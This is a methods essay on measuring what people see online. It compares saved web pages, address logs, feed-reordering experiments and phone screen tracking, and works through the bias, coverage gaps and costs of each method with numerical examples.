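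An earlier experiment randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users to either the standard algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election, and found no significant effect on polarisation. According to Iyer, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 48.1% in the chronological one, while opposing sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. The algorithm therefore showed people about 11% more from each side and less from sources in the middle.

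Both sides in the *Science* dispute cited this experiment. González-Bailón and Lazer wrote that the algorithm increased like-minded posts more than it decreased opposing ones, but by these figures it increased both. Messing cited a result for political posts only, in which the algorithm reduced exposure to like-minded sources. Researchers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same recorded feed depending on whether they count all posts or only political ones, which is another reason to classify what the posts say.

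*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) notes that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its algorithmic feed in 2020, while the experiment was running. The researchers were therefore comparing a chronological feed with the version of the algorithmic feed in use that autumn, which may have been unusually cautious.

### Changing the order of people's feeds

Extensions can also change a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. It worked like this:

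1. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes each one expressed. These included partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence.
3. The server flagged posts that expressed at least four of the eight. In one experiment, it moved them far down the feed. In a second experiment, it added more of them.
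4. The extension displayed the new feed, after a delay of about three seconds the first time.

The study lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. Control groups saw posts in X's own order throughout. At the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

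Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. But the two experiments found opposite effects, as expected if hostile posts affect people's feelings. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

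These control groups let Piccardi and colleagues measure the effect of the posts, but not determine whether X's algorithm promotes them. During the first three days, about 10.6% of the posts people saw were hostile political posts. Without a chronological feed or the pool of available posts to compare against, the researchers could not tell whether the algorithm had raised or lowered that figure. They suspect it had raised it, because political posts attract more engagement than others. But they also found that the hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

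The researchers also had a practical problem because they could not see the posts X had left out of each person's feed. To add hostile posts to a feed, they had to borrow some from other participants' feeds.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the method on Facebook and Reddit as well as X, with 9,386 American participants between September 2024 and February 2025. They assigned each participant to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which the extension applied on all three platforms. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from credible outlets, or replaced some political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

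Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and they spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit.

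These political results combine five treatments and three platforms, so they are not evidence about X in particular. The effect on polarisation was small, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, the effect is similar in size to Levy's result and in the same direction as Piccardi and colleagues' result.

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts from people's feeds, a much more targeted change than switching to the chronological feed. The experiments are compatible if hostile posts affect feelings towards the other party but switching X's algorithm on or off changes the number of such posts too little to matter.

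Stray and colleagues also recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds over the six months. The control group's items are a very large sample of what people saw on three platforms. To find out how the platforms' ranking affected what people saw, a researcher would still need to know what else the platforms could have shown.

### Checking address logs against saved feeds

Researchers who have only web addresses often try to identify news visits that began with a click on Facebook. *Facebook as an Avenue to News* (Schmidt, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of doing this. Between August and October 2021, 739 people in Germany used a browser plugin that logged their visits and saved the public posts they saw on Facebook. This let the researchers check whether a news story had appeared in a person's feed before the visit.

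Three of the methods use the order or timing of visits. The fourth looks for `fbclid`, an identifier that Facebook has added to outgoing links since 2018. It comes after the question mark in the address.

| A news visit counts as coming from Facebook if | Facebook was the last site the person used | The story was in the saved Facebook posts | Share of news visits counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
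| Facebook was the previous visit in the log | 80% | 58% | 3.3% |
| Facebook was the previous visit, and the news visit was not to a homepage | 86% | 68% | 2.6% |
| Facebook was among the three domains visited in the previous 30 seconds | 59% | 58% | 4.4% |
| The address contains `fbclid` | 90% | 90% | 3.3% |

The true accuracy of each method may be higher, because the plugin did not save private posts and some people will have clicked on links in them. But this shouldn't change which method is best.

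Counting the visits that came straight after Facebook gave the same total as counting the identifiers, 3.3% of news visits, but the two methods did not pick out the same visits. By the identifier, 6% of the news visits from Facebook went to hyperpartisan sites. By each of the other methods, only 3% did. The 30-second rule also suggested that about 40% of Facebook users had reached news through the platform during the two months, compared with about a quarter by the identifier. (Robertson and colleagues' rule for Google, which counts pages opened within a minute, is of a similar kind, although this test covered only Facebook.)

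Researchers needed saved feeds to find out which method worked, but others can now use the `fbclid` identifier even if they have only full addresses. They have to look for it before cleaning the data, because the *webtrackR* function that deleted P417's search term would also delete `fbclid`.

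## Missing people, missing devices and the cost of recording content

The 739 Germans whose saved Facebook posts showed which rule to trust had all installed a plugin on a computer. Many people won't do that, and people who do also have phones. A researcher who insists on saved pages may therefore lose more data than she gains. For P417, she could lose data in four ways:

- P417 refuses to take part, or agrees and never installs the extension.
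- She reads on her phone, which the extension doesn't cover.
- She visits a site that the researchers have blocked, or switches on private mode.
- Her feed loads more posts after the extension has saved its copy of the page.

Logs of web addresses also have gaps, because some people refuse to take part, some devices aren't tracked and privacy rules limit what can be collected. These gaps count against recording content only to the extent that recording content makes them larger.

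### People who agree and produce no data

In the 2020 WebTrack study, 3,249 people agreed to be tracked, but the software recorded a visit from only 1,185 of them (36%). That count includes anyone who opened a single page and then gave up. Adam and colleagues think the installation process was part of the reason. Chrome users had to get the extension from Google's store, Firefox users had to add it by hand, and both then had to open it and log in. These steps seem to have put off older people, especially older women, and people with less education.

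GESIS lost a similar proportion. In the second wave of the experiment by Ulloa and colleagues, 493 of the 1,772 people invited took part (28%), compared with 36% in the first. WebTrack's losses were heavier, however, because its rate is calculated from people who had already agreed, while these are calculated from everyone invited.

A low rate doesn't by itself make an estimate wrong. The bias depends on how different the missing people are:

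bias = share of people missing × (average for participants − average for missing people)

Suppose 30% of the WebTrack participants had seen a post about the rent cap, but only 25% of those who dropped out had. With 64% of those who agreed missing, the study would overestimate the share for the whole group by about three percentage points. There would be no bias if the same share of participants and dropouts had seen such a post.

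Researchers often have survey answers from people who drop out, so they can compare the age, education or political interest of those who left and those who stayed, and give more weight to the kinds of participants who are underrepresented. But they can't check what the people who left saw online.

Members of commercial panels are volunteers too, and Adam and colleagues point out that many researchers buy data from the same few panels, so any peculiarity of those panels affects many studies. It is also unclear how many people refuse specifically because they would have to share page content. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to be asked for either web addresses or whole pages.

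Tracking may also change participants' behaviour. Adam and colleagues note that this is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how participants browse when no one is tracking them.

### Devices that nobody tracks

WebTrack did not record activity in Safari, on phones or in apps. According to research that Adam and colleagues cite, all social groups now spend most of their time online on mobile devices, so the extension probably recorded less than half of what most participants did online.

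Commercial panels can track phones, but they also have large gaps. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, found that more than 70% of participants in panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy used at least one device or browser that the panel did not track. Bosch and Revilla (2021), in *When survey science met online tracking*, cite a similar result from Pew in the United States, where only 28% of participants had the tracker on all their devices.

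Bosch Jover and colleagues also simulated how these gaps affect estimates of media exposure and found that the estimates were often substantially biased. The number and type of devices people owned mattered more than their personal characteristics. This makes the bias harder to correct by weighting for age or education, because people of the same age and education may own quite different devices.

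Suppose P417 reads four political articles a week on her laptop and 16 on her phone, while P418 reads eight on a laptop and has no smartphone. P417 reads two and a half times as many political articles as P418, but data from their laptops alone would show P418 reading twice as many as P417. Saving the text of all 12 laptop articles would not correct this error.

A count of zero news visits is especially hard to interpret. The person probably read no news online if the tracker covers everything she uses, but Bosch and Revilla consider the zero's meaning unclear if it covers only some of her devices. Pew Research Center's *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data* (2020) reports that people with untracked devices were more likely to give survey answers that conflicted with their tracking data. This is another reason not to assume that the survey answers are wrong when the two conflict.

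The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where Bosch Jover works, suggests three remedies: surveying people about what they do on their other devices, encouraging them to install trackers on all their devices, and adjusting the estimates statistically. It also warns that the simulations may not capture the full complexity of real browsing. The second remedy is not possible with a tool that exists only for desktop browsers, because it cannot be installed on every device.

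Missing devices can change the kind of content in the data as well as the amount. Kim and Carlson (2026), in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms*, compared the network's television programmes, website and social media accounts in April 2022. About half of the people who followed Fox News did so in more than one way, and those who used only apps were younger. YouTube carried a disproportionate share of prime-time opinion shows, while X carried more of the morning programmes. A researcher with perfect copies of foxnews.com pages would know little about what younger viewers saw from Fox.

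### What people see inside phone apps

Two American studies recorded political content directly on phones. In the larger one, *Digital News Consumption*, Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026) used data from Android phones during the 2024 presidential campaign. With users' permission, software inside a popular app checked the screen every three seconds for more than 500 election-related terms, such as "ballot" and candidates' names. It recorded the term, the time and the app on the screen. The software did the checking on the phone itself, so it didn't have to send anyone's private messages to a server.

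The median person saw an election-related term for about 21 seconds a day, out of more than five and a half hours on the phone. On average, news apps accounted for 0.74% of a person's exposure. For each second of exposure in a news app, people had about 35 seconds on social media. Between the start of September and election day, 9% of people saw any election-related term in a news app.

The software could not record which websites people opened in their phones' browsers. Aridor and colleagues estimated those visits in two ways, and the combined share for news apps and news sites was still between 0.89% and 4.93%. They conclude that inferring exposure from the sources people visit misses most of the political content on phones.

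The 21-second figure is probably too high, if anything. In a test on *New York Times* articles, the terms appeared in 98% of the articles about the election, but only 58% of the articles containing a term were about the election. The sample is also limited because the method doesn't work on iPhones, and only about 40% of Americans use Android. People mostly installed the app to manage their screen time, but Aridor and colleagues surveyed such people and found no sign that they were less interested in politics than others.

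The other study, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts*, used screenshots. Daniel Muise and colleagues paid 115 people $30 each to install an app that captured their screens for two weeks. The app took just under five million screenshots, or roughly one for every five seconds that a screen was on. The researchers classified a small subset by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Slightly under 2% were political. Most of these came from outside the news, and most encounters with political content lasted only seconds.

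Two per cent of the participants' average screen time would be about five minutes a day, far more than 21 seconds. But averages are misleading here, because one participant saw more than an hour of politics a day and many saw only a few seconds. Aridor and colleagues report the median, which heavy users hardly affect. The two studies also defined political content differently.

These results strongly support classifying content instead of sources, since a list of news apps would have missed nearly all of it. But a browser extension couldn't have captured most of that content either, because it was inside apps.

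The phone methods do not replace a saved page either. Aridor and colleagues can tell from a list of terms that "Kamala Harris" was on someone's screen in the TikTok app, but not whether the video attacked or praised her. Screenshots preserve more of the content but intrude much more on privacy. In *An Open-Source Smartphone Screen-Recording Tool with Application to Political Science Research*, Muise, Cornelius and colleagues offer software that other researchers can use to capture them. *Beyond APIs*, a tutorial from the National Internet Observatory, an American tracking project, still describes records of what people see on their phones as even rarer than the social media data that platforms have been withdrawing.

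### Blocked sites and private mode

The GESIS panel's data give an idea of how much information privacy rules remove. About 43 of every 100 visits have just a domain recorded, while only three have a full address but no page content.

GESIS would have lost nearly as much data if it had collected only addresses under the same rules. Most of the loss comes from not recording full addresses for sites judged too sensitive, and saving page content adds very little to it. A commercial company may set different rules. Adam and colleagues cite a study in which the trackers captured every address participants visited, which leaves fewer gaps but collects a good deal of data that political scientists don't need.

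The effect of these gaps depends on what is missing. Losing visits to bank websites does little harm because people rarely encounter politics there. Losing private messages matters more because people argue about politics and send each other articles in them. In the phone data that Aridor and colleagues analysed, messaging and search apps together accounted for about 19% of election-related exposure. A study that doesn't record messaging sites can still describe what Google or a news site showed people, but it can't estimate how much politics they come across online in total.

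Private mode is a less predictable source of error because participants decide when to use it. If P417 turns it on before reading an extreme site she is embarrassed about, the data will lack the pages that a study of extreme sites needs. The GESIS plugin still logs that a visit took place, so researchers can count how often each person used private mode and check, for example, whether people with radical views used it more. If they did, estimates of how much extreme material those people read will be too low.

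Without a login, trackers can also record the activity of other people who use the same device. According to figures that Bosch and Revilla cite, people share 60% of desktop computers and 40% of laptops and tablets to some degree, but only 9% of smartphones.

### One snapshot of a page that keeps changing

WebTrack might not have caught all 40 posts in P417's feed, because it saves only one snapshot per visit. An early snapshot misses everything that loads afterwards, while one taken at the end misses any posts the site has already removed from the page's code, as some sites do once the user has scrolled past them.

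Taking only one snapshot of a page makes almost no difference for an ordinary article. It matters most for feeds, which are also the pages that researchers can't fetch later. A study using single snapshots could underestimate how many political posts someone saw, and the error would be larger for people who scroll for longer. If the software puts the posts people are predicted to like near the top, an early snapshot would also misrepresent the mix of posts they saw.

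This is a limit of WebTrack's design, not of browser extensions in general. Levy's extension recorded Facebook posts as people scrolled, and the researchers who reordered feeds on X intercepted posts before they appeared on screen. Both methods need code written for a particular platform, whereas a simple snapshot works on almost any page.

Even a complete copy of a page's HTML leaves out some content. WebTrack can save the address of a video but not what anyone says in it, so for a feed made up mostly of video, the researcher has little more than titles and captions.

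### What saved pages cost

Adam and colleagues expected WebTrack to provide page content for less than commercial companies charge, but using it still involved expenses that buying a log of web addresses doesn't.

WebTrack ran on a virtual machine with 16 processor cores and 10 terabytes of disk space, half for data and half for a backup. With about 1,200 participants, that provided about four gigabytes of data space per person for ten weeks of browsing. The addresses of all two million visits in the published analysis would fit in less than one gigabyte.

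Running such a server is a bigger burden than paying for disk space. Participants browsed most in the evenings, and at some point a few of them sent so much content at once that they overloaded the server. Encrypting the incoming files added to the load. The team had to build a queue that held files in memory until the server could process them, because pages from the busiest hours might otherwise have been lost.

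Participants also expect money. Ulloa and colleagues offered up to €5 in advance and up to €40 afterwards to people who were active on at least 30 of 60 days. Across both waves, 534 people accounted for 720 participations, so payments could have reached €32,400. The total was probably lower because not everybody earned the maximum.

When platforms change their code, somebody has to repair WebTrack's privacy filters. A broken filter may delete public posts that the researchers wanted, or let through a private post by someone who never agreed to take part. Somebody with the right skills has to watch for these errors for as long as the study lasts, and Facebook usually keeps redesigning its site after a research grant has ended.

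### Sharing the tools and the participants

One way to spread these costs is to build the software and recruit participants once, for many studies. In *Rally and WebScience*, Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 284 papers that had used browsers or devices to study people's behaviour. They found that the effort of building tools and recruiting participants was a recurring obstacle, and they describe the cost of building and maintaining the most promising methods as far beyond researchers' budgets.

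Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, launched a platform called Rally in 2021 with researchers at Princeton University. In *Take control over your data with Rally*, Mozilla promised users control over who could use their data. American adults installed an add-on and chose which studies to join. WebScience, a companion toolkit, gave researchers ready-made code for measuring people's attention to pages and movement between them. A pilot study of political and Covid news enrolled 2,709 people over four months. One month of the study yielded 4,466,200 page visits from 1,817 people.

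Kohlbrenner and colleagues presented the Rally platform at a conference in Hamburg that opened on 23 April 2023. Two days earlier, Mozilla had archived Rally's code and marked it as deprecated. Academics at several institutions and an investigative newsroom had been using Rally. They could still read the code but would have had to maintain it themselves.

The US National Internet Observatory, at Northeastern University in Boston, relies on public money rather than a company. Stening reports in *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* that it began with a $15.7 million grant from the National Science Foundation. Its browser extension saves snapshots of pages, and it also has apps for Android and iPhone. Participants answer surveys and receive $10 or $15 after using the software for at least 30 days.

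According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022, and between 2,000 and 3,000 are currently active. The grant comes to $1,570 per participant, roughly a hundred times what a participant earns. That figure includes software and secure computers that serve many studies, and it will fall as more people join. Other academics can propose studies of the data. The Observatory says they send their queries to a protected computing cluster and get back results.

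The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Covers | Participants | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla Rally | Firefox, in the United States | 2,709 in the pilot study | Mozilla archived the code in April 2023 |
| National Internet Observatory | Browser extension, Android and iPhone apps, in the United States | About 10,000 so far, with 2,000 to 3,000 active | Still collecting data |
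| GESIS | Chrome, Firefox and Edge on computers, in Germany | About 700 tracked continuously | Still collecting data |

GESIS offers the most to a researcher with little money, since it maintains the plugin, advises on its use and lets academics add survey questions. But its panel is small and doesn't cover phones. The Observatory, in the United States, does cover phones, although an app can't necessarily save what another app displays the way an extension saves a page. Both systems still depend on who agrees to take part. The Observatory recruits through online advertisements, then requires people to download the software, give consent, complete a survey and stay active for a month, and some will drop out at every step.

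### When 500 people are better than 5,000

Suppose a researcher can afford either saved pages from 500 people or addresses from 5,000. She wants to know what share of adults came across an argument about the rent cap online last week, and the true answer is 30%. Statisticians compare such options with this formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates would be from the truth on average if she repeated the study many times. Variance is the random part, which *Errors of nonobservation*, a chapter on survey methods, illustrates with samples that give different results each time. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people:

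variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

With 500 people, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 500, or 0.00042. Its square root is about 0.02, so an unbiased estimate would typically be off by about two percentage points. With 5,000 people, the variance is 0.000042 and the typical error is about 0.6 points.

If the saved pages give unbiased answers, the smaller study is better once the bias of the address measure exceeds:

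√(0.00042 − 0.000042) = 0.019

That is about two percentage points. The square root of the total error shows what happens on either side of that threshold:

| Bias of the address measure | Typical error, 5,000 people with addresses | Typical error, 500 people with saved pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 point | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
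| 5 points | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |

Buying more addresses would barely help in the last row. With 50,000 people, the typical error would still be five points, because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias.

Two points is a small difference, and an address measure that misses arguments in search results and feeds could easily be off by more. But a researcher who only wants to know how many people opened an article on the subject should probably take the 5,000, because addresses often include headline words that show the topic.

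Some evidence suggests that tracking measures suffer more from bias than from noise. In the doctoral thesis *Challenging the gold standard*, Bosch Jover (2023) tested thousands of ways to measure media exposure from tracking data. The measures gave very consistent results (high reliability) but captured media exposure poorly (low validity). A bigger sample can't fix this kind of error. Some of the bias Bosch Jover identified comes from devices that weren't tracked, and a desktop extension would make that part worse.

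### Why the two samples are seldom equally good

The calculation assumes that the 500 and the 5,000 are equally representative of adults. If people who install a page-saving extension are unusual, estimates from the 500 would also be biased. If that bias were three points, the 500 would be the better choice only when the address measure's bias exceeded about 3.6 points.

Even a small difference between the participants and the people who drop out can produce such a bias. In the WebTrack study, 64% of the people who agreed to take part never sent any data. At that rate, a difference of just over three points between the two groups makes the estimate wrong by two points. The missing phones could easily add to this error.

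Biases can also cancel out. Suppose the address measure misses arguments in feeds, which lowers its estimate by five points, but the panel has too many people who are keen on politics, which raises it by three. The estimate will be about 28%, two points too low. Suppose the saved pages miss nothing, but the 500 who agreed to share them are even keener on politics, so the estimate is 35%. The typical error is then about two points for the addresses and more than five for the saved pages, although the saved pages are a far better record of what each participant saw. (Nobody should count on errors cancelling, of course, since a researcher rarely knows their size or direction.)

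The condition can also fail in a way that favours the saved pages. The GESIS panel came partly from random samples, while commercial panels generally consist of people who volunteered. If those volunteers are the more unusual group, the sample of 5,000 has two sources of bias, while the sample of 500 may have hardly any.

The sample size in the variance formula is the number of people, and one person's visits tend to resemble each other. A researcher with two million saved pages from 1,185 participants therefore has a sample size of 1,185. A few people who read the news all day can considerably shift her estimate of the share of visits that are political.

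### Using a small study to correct a large one

Researchers can sometimes combine the two methods. For example, they can buy records of the web addresses 5,000 people visited, save the pages another 500 people saw, and use the smaller group to find out how much the address measure misses.

Suppose the address measure gives 22% among the 5,000. Among the 500, she can apply the same measure to the addresses of the saved pages and compare it with what the pages contained. If it misses eight people in every 100 who came across an argument about the rent cap, and never counts anyone wrongly, the corrected estimate is 22% + 8%, or 30%. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the two parts:

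(0.22 × 0.78 / 5,000) + (0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.00018

The typical error is 1.3 points, compared with two points using only the 500 people's saved pages and eight using the uncorrected addresses. She would need saved pages from nearly 1,200 people to get the same error without the address log.

This design is also less sensitive to who agrees to share their pages. The 500 can be more interested in politics than other people, as long as the address measure misses the same number of people per 100 among them as among the 5,000. That won't hold if people with little interest in politics get most of it from their feeds and few of them install the extension. The eight-point correction will then be too small. The pages from the 500 also can't correct for anything people see on their phones.
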